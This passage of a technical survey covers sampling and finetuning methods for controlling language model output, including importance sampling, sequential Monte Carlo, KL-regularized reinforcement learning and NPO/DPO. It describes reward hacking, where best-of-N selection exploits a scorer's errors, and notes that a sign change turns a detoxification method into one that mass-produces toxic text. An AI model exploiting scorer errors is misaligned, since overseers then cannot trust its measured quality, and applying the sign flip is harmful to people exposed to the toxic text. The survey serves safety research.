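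A better proposal matters most for rare texts. Suppose bad texts have a total probability of one in 100,000 under the base model, and a proposal produces them half the time, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each bad text then has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and every other text has a weight of zero. A hundred draws from the proposal give an estimate of the bad texts' total probability with a standard error of about 10%. Matching that accuracy would take about ten million draws from the base model.

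The proposal must produce every kind of bad text often enough for it to appear in the sample. If it writes slurs readily but almost never writes threats, 100 draws will probably contain no threats, and the weights of the slurs will be so even that the estimate of Z looks reliable. In the rare run that contains a threat, the threat's weight will be enormous. The estimate is still right on average, but most individual estimates will be too low.

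### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) argues that weighting complete texts suits language models poorly because they write one token at a time. The program has to finish each text before weighting it, even if the text went hopelessly wrong at the third word. Sequential Monte Carlo instead extends several partial texts together, which statisticians call particles. At each step it weights them, copies the promising ones and drops others.

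Suppose a program is meant to avoid insults, starts from "My neighbour is", and keeps four partial texts. It estimates the lookahead function ψ, which here is the chance of an acceptable ending ("Predicting how a partial text will end"). The base model proposes each next token, so the weight for a step is ψ of the extended text divided by ψ of the text before it. At the first step the divisor is the same for all four texts, so the program can use ψ of the extended text as the weight.

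| Step | Partial text | ψ before | ψ after | Weight | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | same for all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | such | same for all | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | kind | same for all | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | very | same for all | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | a total | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | kind and | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
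| 2 | kind but | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | very helpful | 0.40 | 0.84 | 2.10 | 2.1 | 2 |

The program fills the four places by drawing texts at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. The first-step weights add up to 2, so "kind" has 45% of the total and gets 1.8 places on average. In this run, "kind" gets two places and "such" gets none. All four texts then have equal weight again, and the base model extends each one separately, so the two copies of "kind" can continue differently.

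At the second step, "very helpful" gets more than twice the weight of "kind and", although it is slightly less likely to end well. The first selection already penalized "very" because it was less likely to end well. Dividing by the old ψ undoes that penalty now that the text has turned out better than expected. Without the division, the program would penalize the same risk again at every step.

At the last token, sequential Monte Carlo replaces the estimate of ψ with φ of the finished text. With a hard ban, this gives any bad text a weight of zero. A program that only applies an estimated ψ to the next-token probabilities lacks this correction. With enough partial texts, sequential Monte Carlo approaches σ even if ψ is inaccurate, though it can need a very large number of them if ψ is poor.

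The program can also propose tokens with the next-token rule, using its estimate of ψ. The weight for a step is then

Σ p0(v | x) × ψ(x, v) / ψ(x), summed over all next tokens v

If ψ satisfies the backward recursion, this is always 1, and there is nothing left to correct. Uneven weights reveal errors in ψ.

#### How the weights degenerate

If the program doesn't copy and drop texts, each text's weights from successive steps multiply. If one text gets a weight of 1.2 at every step and another gets 0.8, the first outweighs the second by a factor of more than 3,000 after 20 steps. *A forward-only scheme for online learning of proposal distributions in particle filters* (2026) describes how a few particles end up with most of the weight and represent the target badly. The program still uses computation to extend all the others.

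The effective sample size measures how far this has gone:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

Four equal weights give 4, and a single text with all the weight gives 1. The second-step weights in the example give 16/5.94, or about 2.7. Many programs copy and drop texts only when this number falls below a threshold, such as half the number of texts.

Copying evens out the weights but reduces variety. After two steps in the example, all four remaining texts begin with "kind" or "very". After 20 steps they may well share most of their words, and if ψ wrongly favoured that shared opening, the texts with better openings are gone. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), which studies this loss of ancestry in another type of language model, notes that some drawing schemes are less random than the one used here and can guarantee, for example, that a text with 1.8 expected copies gets either one or two. This prevents texts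 from being lost through bad luck but doesn't help a text whose ψ is too low.

### Finding rare toxic stories

Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on a search for toxic stories. They gave TinyStories-33M the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a" and accepted only stories for which a toxicity classifier's non-toxic logit was −5 or lower, which corresponds to a probability of toxicity above 99%. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one.

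Importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally produced no such story. Sequential Monte Carlo with the same proposal and a learned ψ came close to the target only with a large number of partial texts. When ψ also guided the choice of tokens, both methods reached the target with orders of magnitude fewer samples. Copying and dropping partial texts then made no visible difference, because the proposal already used what ψ had learned. Most of the gain therefore came from the learned proposal. The comparison counts samples but not the compute needed to train ψ, so the method is worthwhile mainly for someone who wants many toxic stories from the same prompt.

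Learning ψ is difficult when the target is rare, because few training examples succeed. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with their tenth-power potential. They responded by finetuning the story model on the output of sequential Monte Carlo, learning a new ψ for the finetuned model, and repeating the process. Each time, they adjusted the potential so that the target stayed the same. The stories became more toxic with each round, and the method needed fewer partial texts.

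*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. The program pauses at intervals and groups the partial texts by signs of coming toxicity, such as the model's hidden states. It then runs about the same number of continuations from each group, adjusting their weights so that each group keeps its total weight. Suppose 98 of 100 partial stories look harmless and two look suspicious, each with a weight of 0.01. The program runs 50 continuations from each group, giving the harmless ones a weight of 0.0196 each and the suspicious ones 0.0004. It therefore explores 50 continuations of the suspicious openings instead of two. The estimated probability of toxicity is right on average however the program forms the groups, although bad groups make the estimate noisier.

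#### A change of sign

The same program can find bad texts or avoid them. A developer switches between the two by replacing exp(βr) with exp(−βr), or by swapping the 0 and the 1 in a hard ban. With a hard ban, the developer can also reuse the lookahead function, because the chance of a bad ending is one minus the chance of an acceptable one. Zhao and colleagues warn that, with "a single sign change", anyone with access to a model's weights could turn a method for producing harmless text into one for producing harmful text.

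Finding bad text requires a much more accurate estimate of ψ than avoiding it, though. Suppose an opening leads to a bad ending once in 100,000 times, and the estimate is off by 0.001. For avoiding bad text, 0.999 is almost as good as the correct 0.99999. For finding it, an estimate of 0.001 is a hundred times too high, and the program may spend most of its computation on harmless openings. Sequential Monte Carlo is therefore most useful for finding bad text. If bad texts are rare and a good test exists, rejection sampling avoids them with almost no extra computation.

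### Guiding without a learned lookahead

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied sequential Monte Carlo to programming, mathematics and science questions without training a lookahead function. The program keeps 16 partial answers and extends them in blocks of 64 tokens for code or 512 for the other tasks. It weights the partial answers with rewards, such as the results of running unit tests on code.

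When the effective sample size falls too low, the program copies and drops answers as usual. It then tries to restore variety among the copies with low rewards by writing a new last block for each. To compare the old and new blocks, it samples two short continuations of each and estimates how well they will turn out. It accepts the new block with a probability that depends on this comparison (a Metropolis–Hastings step). This extra sampling replaces the learned ψ and is done only for the low-reward copies.

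These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B, one of three models they tested:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Best-of-N | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, no lookahead | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| Full method | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| Finetuned with GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

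The comparison with the version without lookahead is the most informative because both use the same rewards. Looking ahead and rewriting copies added 6 to 9 points. The other gaps are harder to interpret. In a test with varying amounts of computation, best-of-N stopped improving after 16 samples, but it ranked answers by the model's own probabilities, while the full method could use unit tests. The GRPO model was trained on mathematics, so its low programming score is weak evidence about finetuning in general. On a model specialized in mathematics, GRPO scored 78.5% on MATH500 and the full method scored 78.2%.

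None of these tasks involved harmful text. Code is an unusually favourable case because running half-finished code can give reliable information about it, while there is no comparable check for a partly written insult.

### Selecting texts that exploit the scorer

Suppose one text in 1,000 is gibberish to which the reward model mistakenly gives its highest score. Best-of-N returns gibberish whenever the N candidates include such a text, which happens 0.4% of the time for N = 4, 6% for N = 64 and 63% for N = 1,000. A tester who tried only small values of N might never notice the fault. Rejection sampling with a threshold on the same reward would leave the gibberish at about 0.1%, provided that most texts pass, because it doesn't favour the highest-scoring texts over others that pass. Rejection sampling is therefore safer for someone who only wants to exclude bad texts.

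Researchers call the exploitation of a scorer's errors reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which quality first rises with N and then falls. Gui and colleagues explain when the fall occurs by treating the score as true quality, which has a limited range, plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, extremely large ones are so rare that a very high score remains good evidence of quality, and increasing N keeps helping. If the errors have heavy tails, an extreme score almost always reflects an extreme error. Such errors are as likely for poor texts as for good ones, so quality eventually drops back to the base model's average. For some error distributions between these cases, quality levels off.

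Results can be even worse if the scorer is less reliable on bad texts, which seems likely for odd or evasive ones. Bad texts then produce most of the extreme scores, and best-of-N can do worse than picking at random. In one simulation where quality fell as N grew, the scorer still ranked pairs of texts correctly about 83% of the time. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem because they mostly cover typical texts, which best-of-N rarely returns when N is large.

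Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare with real reward models. In public data with 32 answers per question, they occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy didn't clearly decline with any of four reward models when they were given the question. When one of them was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256. These results can't rule out a decline at larger N, because a fault in the top thousandth of texts hardly shows in a few hundred samples.

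#### Selecting less aggressively

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, tested best-of-N and soft best-of-N with larger samples, up to 1,024 answers, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With both methods, past some point, accuracy typically fell while the reward kept rising. These results are less encouraging than those of Gui and colleagues, perhaps because of the larger N or the particular reward models.

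Their remedy is to weaken the selection for some prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N weights a text by exp(r/λ), where λ is 1/β. A more cautious rule makes the weight grow only linearly with r. Best-of-Tails uses a formula that lies between the two:

[1 + (α − 1) × r/λ]^(1/(α−1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential rule, and at α = 2 it is linear. If λ = 0.1 and two texts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, the exponential rule gives the first text 55 times the weight of the second, compared with 2.5 times at α = 1.5 and 1.7 times at α = 2. A few overrated texts can therefore do much less damage at α = 2, but a few excellent ones also gain less.

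The program chooses α for each prompt based on the highest rewards among the samples. It moves α toward 2 if many texts score close to the maximum and toward 1 if high scores are rare. In the experiments, this method reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and avoided the decline of the exponential one. However, the program uses only the reward model's scores, so it can't distinguish a reward model that is easily fooled from an easy question with mostly good answers. Many texts may score near the maximum in either case. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

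Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend plain best-of-N. They measure success by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the selected text to one from the base model. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if N is well chosen and the reward model usually agrees with the judge about pairs of typical texts. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, so they add a version that limits how far selection can depart from the base model, and prove that its performance does not decline as N grows. But win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as the same loss, so it is a poor measure for rare harms.

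Wang and colleagues' method, SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), combines several scorers. It gives each candidate a weighted sum of their scores, which can be rewards or log-probabilities from other language models. It learns the weights from 200 questions with known answers, and a scorer that tends to be wrong can get a negative weight.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions about images, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. Following the reward alone was only as accurate as the reward model. SLOP gave more weight to the base model as the reward became less reliable. When the reward model's accuracy fell below 40%, roughly the level of guessing, SLOP gave it a negative weight and gained some accuracy from its mistakes.

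On school mathematics problems with four small language models, SLOP's gains over the best version of best-of-N were modest. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62.8% when Gemma-3-1B wrote the candidates, and stayed about the same when Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, wrote them. With Gemma's candidates, SLOP had mainly learned to rely on Phi's scores, which it gave by far the largest weight.

Wang and colleagues did not test toxicity. Calibration would be harder there because someone would have to judge each text for harm, whereas a mathematics problem has a known answer. As in LARA's search for λ, the calibration texts would also hardly ever include a rare failure.

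## Finetuning a model toward the target

A finetuned model writes at its normal speed, with no second model or filter beside it, so all the difficulty lies in the training.

### Training on clean text

The simplest method is to continue the base model's ordinary training on text without the unwanted content. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) introduced this extra training, called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), to adapt models to particular subjects. Gehman and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, using web documents chosen for low toxicity. After this training, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 48% to 23% for harmless prompts and from 88% to 59% for toxic ones. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) also found DAPT more effective than the decoding-time method it tested.

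DAPT lowers the probability of bad text only indirectly. Each training step raises the logit of the document's next token and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. This treats an insult like any other word that didn't appear, and the downward push weakens as the insult becomes less likely. If the model gives the insult a probability of 0.001, removing it altogether would improve the loss at that step by only about 0.001.

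Clean documents also contain few hostile openings, so the model is rarely trained to continue one politely. That may be why toxic prompts still elicit toxic text so readily after DAPT. Gehman and colleagues instead suggest that the model may have memorized toxic text, or that toxic examples may be more salient and so harder to unlearn.

DAPT doesn't aim at σ either. It minimizes the KL divergence from the clean corpus to the model, so the model picks up the corpus's subjects and style as well as its clean language. A developer can fix this by sampling texts from the base model and training on only those that pass the test. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, tried this with the rule that every text must contain the word "amazing". They drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word, and trained on most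 of those. When the model was best at predicting the held-out texts, only 56% of its output contained "amazing". Further training raised the share, but by then the model was memorizing its examples. Every training text obeyed the rule, so the shortfall came from fitting the model. With a ban on a rare word, training starts much closer to the target, because the base model already obeys the ban nearly all the time.

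### Learning from scored samples

Reinforcement learning lets the model write bad texts during training and pushes their probability down. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It needs the gradient of the average reward, the direction in which to change the weights. Since ∇pθ(s) = pθ(s) × ∇log pθ(s),

∇E[r(s)] = Σ r(s) × ∇pθ(s) = E[ r(s) × ∇log pθ(s) ]

A program can estimate the right-hand side from samples. It never has to differentiate the reward, which can therefore come from a word list or a human judge. With a KL penalty, the score of a text becomes

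R(s) = r(s) − (1/β) × log( pθ(s) / p0(s) )

and the best possible model is σ ("The distribution that both families aim at").

Subtracting a baseline from each score makes the gradient estimate less noisy. If the baseline doesn't depend on the text being scored, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇log pθ(s) over the model's own texts is zero. A common choice is the average score of the other texts in the batch.

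In a hypothetical example of one update, the model writes four answers to a prompt, β is 2, and the reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for an insult.

| Answer | Reward | log(pθ/p0) | Score R | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful reply | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | +0.27 |
| Another helpful reply | 1 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.43 | +0.67 |
| Insult | 0 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
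| Stock apology | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.73 | −0.53 |

The program multiplies each answer's ∇log pθ(s) by the difference in the last column, adds up the results and takes a small step in the direction of the sum. The helpful replies become more likely and the insult less likely. The apology also becomes less likely, although it is acceptable. It is already five times as likely as under the base model, so the penalty lowers its score to 0.2, below the average of the other three. Without the baseline, the step would have made the insult more likely, because its score of 0.3 is positive.

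The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token of the insult gets the same push, including harmless ones such as "you". The pushes on "you" cancel only over many samples, where it also appears in good answers.

A single step spreads the lost probability differently from σ. In the earlier example, the tokens "fair", "a" and "late" had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 after "The referee was". If the insult begins with "a", a step of size 1 on the logits with a difference of −0.40 changes these probabilities to 0.760, 0.158 and 0.082. "Fair" gains all the probability that "a" loses, plus a little from "late".

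Sampling is expensive, so PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes several steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated model. For each token, PPO computes ρ, its present probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, and maximizes

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the score minus the baseline and clip keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, a token from a good answer that started at 0.10 gets no further push once it reaches 0.12, and one from a bad answer gets none below 0.08. PPO usually takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward, while GRPO uses the average over a group of answers to the same prompt. Outdated samples affect the KL penalty too, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, examine what weighting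 each form of the penalty needs for a correct gradient.

Penalizing bad samples can work much better than training the model on clean ones. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), reinforcement learning cut GPT-2's toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 70% to 4%. DAPT, which finetunes on clean text, came second, ahead of PPLM and DExperts. But the reinforcement learning method learns only from text the model writes, which will hardly ever include a one-in-a-million failure ("Finetuning with a learned search for bad outputs").

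### From constraints to a target

A reward scores one text at a time, but some faults appear only across many texts. Khalifa and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 that wrote short biographies, and only 7.4% of them were about women, though no single biography of a man is at fault. If the developers rewarded every biography of a woman, the model with the highest reward would write only about women.

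They start instead from constraints. A feature g(s) is a number computed from a text, such as 1 if the biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and a constraint fixes its average over the model's output. An average of 1 is a hard constraint that every text must satisfy. An average of 0.5 constrains only the share. Of all the distributions that meet the constraints, they choose the one with the smallest divergence D(σ‖p0), which has the form

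σ(s) = p0(s) × exp( λ₁g₁(s) + λ₂g₂(s) + … ) / Z

or comes arbitrarily close to it. The exponential is the potential, and for a hard constraint λ goes to infinity, which gives the hard ban. For one yes-or-no feature with a share b under the base model and a desired share t,

exp(λ) = t(1 − b) / ( b(1 − t) )

Raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50% therefore means multiplying the weight of each biography of a woman by 12.5. To control several features at once, the program draws 20,000 texts from the base model and adjusts the λs until the reweighted averages match the targets.

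If the feature serves as the reward, λ equals β, so a developer can choose the share of acceptable output and calculate β from it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends this because β is hard to interpret by itself. To get 90% acceptable output, β has to be 4.4 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, 2.2 if it succeeds half the time, and 0 if it already succeeds 90% of the time. Using the same β for base models with different success rates therefore sets a different target share for each.

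The next step is to train a model to match σ. Khalifa and colleagues minimize D(σ‖pθ), which amounts to ordinary training on texts drawn from σ. Since they can't draw from σ directly, they draw from a proposal q and weight each text by its importance weight. This is the distributional policy gradient:

change in θ = step size × ( p0(s) × φ(s) / q(s) ) × ∇log pθ(s)

The proposal q starts as the base model, and the program replaces it with pθ whenever pθ seems closer to σ. In tests with single words, these updates helped more for rarer words. They also make the method self-limiting, because once q is pθ, a text's weight shrinks as the model learns to write it more often. The plain reward in REINFORCE stays the same however often the model writes the text.

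One hard constraint was that every text be "very positive" according to a classifier. Each trained model generated 10,000 texts. With PPO and a KL penalty, two sentences made up 80% of the output. When REINFORCE used the unnormalized target probability as its reward, all 10,000 texts were the same sentence, which thanked supporters of local journalism. The published examples from the distributional method each occurred once. Across 17 hard constraints, PPO satisfied the constraint slightly more often than the distributional method, but its text was less varied and its training less stable. The distributional method had not reached 100% satisfaction when training stopped, but it was still improving.

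With the constraint on the share of women, the figure rose from 7.4% to 36.7%, well short of the 50% they had asked for. (Their main text gives 35.6%.) They also combined this goal with a hard constraint on the subject's profession:

| Required profession | Share before | Share after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
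| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

All the shares moved toward the goal, but the model stayed further from it for professions that were rarer to begin with. The measurements are crude, since the program identified women by counting pronouns and professions by using word lists. Still, a quarter of the texts broke the rule, so finetuning made compliance more likely but did not guarantee it.

### Two directions of divergence

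PPO with a KL penalty minimizes D(pθ‖σ), and the distributional policy gradient minimizes D(σ‖pθ). Both divergences are zero when pθ = σ, so the choice between them matters when the model can't match σ exactly.

Suppose σ gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" a probability of 0.49 each, and the mix-ups "New Angeles" and "Los York" 0.01 each. Suppose also that the model can't make the second word depend on the first. The table shows the model's best fit in each direction.

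| | Target σ | Smallest D(pθ‖σ) | Smallest D(σ‖pθ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.49 | 0.953 | 0.25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.49 | 0.0006 | 0.25 |
| New Angeles | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.25 |
| Los York | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.25 |
| D(pθ‖σ) | 0 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| D(σ‖pθ) | 0 | 2.96 | 0.60 |

D(pθ‖σ) averages over the texts that the model writes. Mix-ups raise it a lot because σ gives them so little probability, while leaving out Los Angeles raises it only a little, so the model settles on one peak. It could equally have settled on Los Angeles. D(σ‖pθ) averages over the texts in the target. Leaving out a peak raises this divergence a lot, so the model covers both peaks even though half its output is mix-ups. Researchers call the first direction mode-seeking, a mode being a peak, and the second mass-covering.

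If the mix-ups are the unwanted outputs, the mode-seeking model produces them 4.7% of the time, compared with 2% under σ. The mass-covering model's outputs are more varied, but 50% of them are mix-ups.

A real language model can let one word depend on another, but Dymetman cites work showing that even some simple rules lead to targets that no ordinary model can match. He illustrates this with texts of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which are acceptable if the first token equals the last. The base model's texts satisfy this rule 35% of the time. The trained model conditions each token only on the previous one, so the third token cannot depend directly on the first. Trained with a KL penalty at β = 5, it puts 97% of its probability on the three texts that repeat a single token. At β = 10, it puts 97% on just one of them. When the same model is trained to minimize D(σ‖pθ) for the hard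 rule, its texts stay varied but satisfy the rule only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model.

The model can collapse even when it is able to represent σ. When Dymetman trained the base model with a large β, it still collapsed to nearly a single text, because moving toward that text gave a steep early gain in reward. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate β largely avoided this.

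### Other divergences

Both KL divergences belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(pθ‖σ) = Σ σ(s) × f( pθ(s) / σ(s) )

Setting f(t) = t log t gives D(pθ‖σ), and f(t) = −log t gives D(σ‖pθ). Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, proved that one algorithm can minimize any of them. It is REINFORCE with the reward replaced by −f′(pθ(s)/σ(s)), where f′ is the derivative of f. Apart from constants that a baseline removes, these are the resulting scores for texts that the model writes too rarely, too often or not rarely enough for a ban:

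| Divergence | Score | σ is 100 times pθ | σ is a hundredth of pθ | σ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(σ‖pθ) | σ/pθ | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |
| D(pθ‖σ) | log(σ/pθ) | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Total variation | 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + σ/pθ) − log 2 | 3.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it never becomes infinite.

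The scores explain much of what Go and colleagues found. In one task, GPT-2 had to include the word "Wikileaks", which the base model uses in about eight texts per million. Under D(σ‖pθ), a text with the word initially scores 125,000 and every other text scores 0, so the model changes abruptly whenever the word turns up. Under Jensen–Shannon, the initial scores are about 11 and −0.7. On tasks that required a particular word, training on D(σ‖pθ) gave worse results than the alternatives, even when the results were measured by D(σ‖pθ) itself. On a sentiment task, D(pθ‖σ) produced the most positive text but the least variety. Jensen–Shannon gave a good compromise in all their experiments, and the ranking of the methods stayed much the same for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

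The table also shows a drawback of using a bounded divergence for a hard ban. Under Jensen–Shannon, a banned text's score can't fall below −0.7, however serious the text is. Training still lowers the probability of such texts whenever they appear, but it penalizes a banned text hardly more than one that is only a hundred times too common.

### Diversity and reliability since 2025

Recent work in this line mostly concerns mathematics and code, where a program can check answers exactly. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to write proofs for the proof checker Lean. Their target was the base model's distribution with the failed proofs removed. They used α-divergences, which run from D(σ‖pθ) at α = 0 to D(pθ‖σ) at α = 1, with the score

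min( (σ/pθ)^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

At α = 0.999, nearly all correct proofs score close to 0 and failed ones score −1, so the method behaves like plain REINFORCE. At α = 0.25, a correct proof scores higher if the model rarely generates it. Without the cap of 10, training is unstable at low α.

On 200 held-out problems, GRPO without a KL penalty did far better than the base model on the first attempt, but the base model caught up once each had 16 attempts. For one problem, all 16 of the GRPO model's proofs were identical. The model trained with α = 0.25 solved the most problems within 256 attempts, while the one trained with α = 0.999 matched GRPO on first attempts and usually kept more variety. A strong KL penalty also preserved GRPO's variety, so changing the divergence isn't the only way to keep it.

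This trade-off is worthwhile for proofs, because a failed attempt only wastes some computation. But a harmful answer may reach a user, so the first attempt matters. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that looser adherence to the test could be more worrying when the aim is to make a model follow rules of behaviour.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, instead replaced the usual penalty, D(pθ‖p0), with D(p0‖pθ) or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The new penalty makes the model rehearse its earlier answers, and it applies only to questions that the base model nearly always answers correctly. Harder questions have no penalty. In mathematics and database queries, this method beat GRPO on both single and repeated attempts. Models trained with the usual penalty or none still solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

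Restricting the penalty in this way would matter even more for harmful text, because p0 includes harmful texts too, and a penalty on D(p0‖pθ) for every prompt would make them harder to remove. The mass-covering direction isn't always better for mathematics either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results from the usual direction on a small Qwen model, probably because the mass-covering direction kept the model's choices more random than the task required.

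In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that σ itself can be narrow, so the divergence may not be the main cause of lost variety. With a penalty weight of 0.001, β is 1,000, and a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio between two texts' probabilities by 22,000. A model that matches σ perfectly then has almost no variety. If the rewards are equal, a 99-to-1 preference in the base model stays at 99 to 1 for any β. They also show that switching the penalty to D(p0‖pθ) changes the target, and the new target may not cover all the good answers either.

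Their remedy is to give rare good texts just enough extra reward to make all good texts equally likely under the target. In their tests, this increased variety without lowering quality. But it deliberately discards the base model's proportions, which keep σ fluent. If a scorer mistakenly approves a strange text that the base model would almost never write, this method makes that text as likely as the best answers. The risk is considerable when the scorer is a toxicity classifier, though small when it is a proof checker.

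Other researchers have kept looking for ways to prevent collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing average reward itself and divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates D(σ‖pθ) within groups of sampled answers. In September 2026, *Forty Shades of Blue* still described repetitive output as a frequent result of training on reward alone.

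## Finetuning against examples of bad text

Reinforcement learning can make bad texts less likely only if they appear among the model's samples. Developers often already have bad texts, for example from user complaints, and can train against those directly. The methods for doing so all move the weights opposite to ∇log pθ(s), the direction that makes a bad text s more likely. They differ in how strongly they do this, and some also move the weights to make a good text more likely.

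### Four losses

The simplest loss is log pθ(s). Minimizing it is gradient ascent on the usual training loss, and it gives every bad text a weight of 1. If an unwanted token has probability p, each step pushes its logit down in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is strongest when p is near 0.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted token. The push on the token's logit equals p, so it weakens as the token becomes less likely. Researchers first used this loss to reduce repetition, and *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes two versions. In one, every token that already occurs in the text counts as unwanted, unless it is the correct next token. In the other, the program samples continuations from the model, penalizes the tokens in repeated phrases, and alternates these steps with ordinary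 training. Both versions apply the loss to individual tokens. If it were applied to the probability of a whole text, which might be 10⁻²⁰, it would have practically no effect.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, compare a bad text's present probability with its probability under the base model. The loss of their method, NPO, is

(2/λ) × log( 1 + (pθ(s)/p0(s))^λ )

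where λ is 1/β, the weight of the KL penalty. (Papers on NPO and DPO call this weight β.) The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2 / ( 1 + (p0(s)/pθ(s))^λ )

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. As λ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. The table shows the push on the logit of a single unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 under the base model.

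| Present probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO, λ = 1 | NPO, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

Unlikelihood training can make a common mistake uncommon, but it hardly affects a one-in-a-million failure. Gradient ascent pushes at full strength even when almost nothing is left to remove. NPO falls between the two. On long texts it slows down sooner than the last column suggests, because its weight depends on the probability of the entire text. For example, if each of 100 tokens becomes 37% less likely, the text becomes about 10²⁰ times less likely, and with λ = 0.1 the NPO weight falls to 0.02.

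Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a good one g and a bad one b. Its loss follows from the target of KL-regularized training ("Finetuning a model toward the target"). Solving the formula for σ for the reward gives

r(s) = λ log( σ(s)/p0(s) ) + λ log Z

A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the chance that people prefer g to b as sigmoid(r(g) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The unknown log Z cancels in the difference. Putting pθ in place of σ and training it to predict the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

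−log sigmoid( λ log(pθ(g)/p0(g)) − λ log(pθ(b)/p0(b)) )

This requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Leaving out the good answer gives NPO, apart from a constant factor.

Each step raises log pθ(g) and lowers log pθ(b), both with the weight λ(1 − a), where a is the sigmoid in the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains that this weight shrinks as the model separates the two answers better than the base model did. But the weight depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities, so if both answers become a thousand times less likely, it is the same as it was at the start, and training still lowers the probability of the bad answer.

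### Collapse

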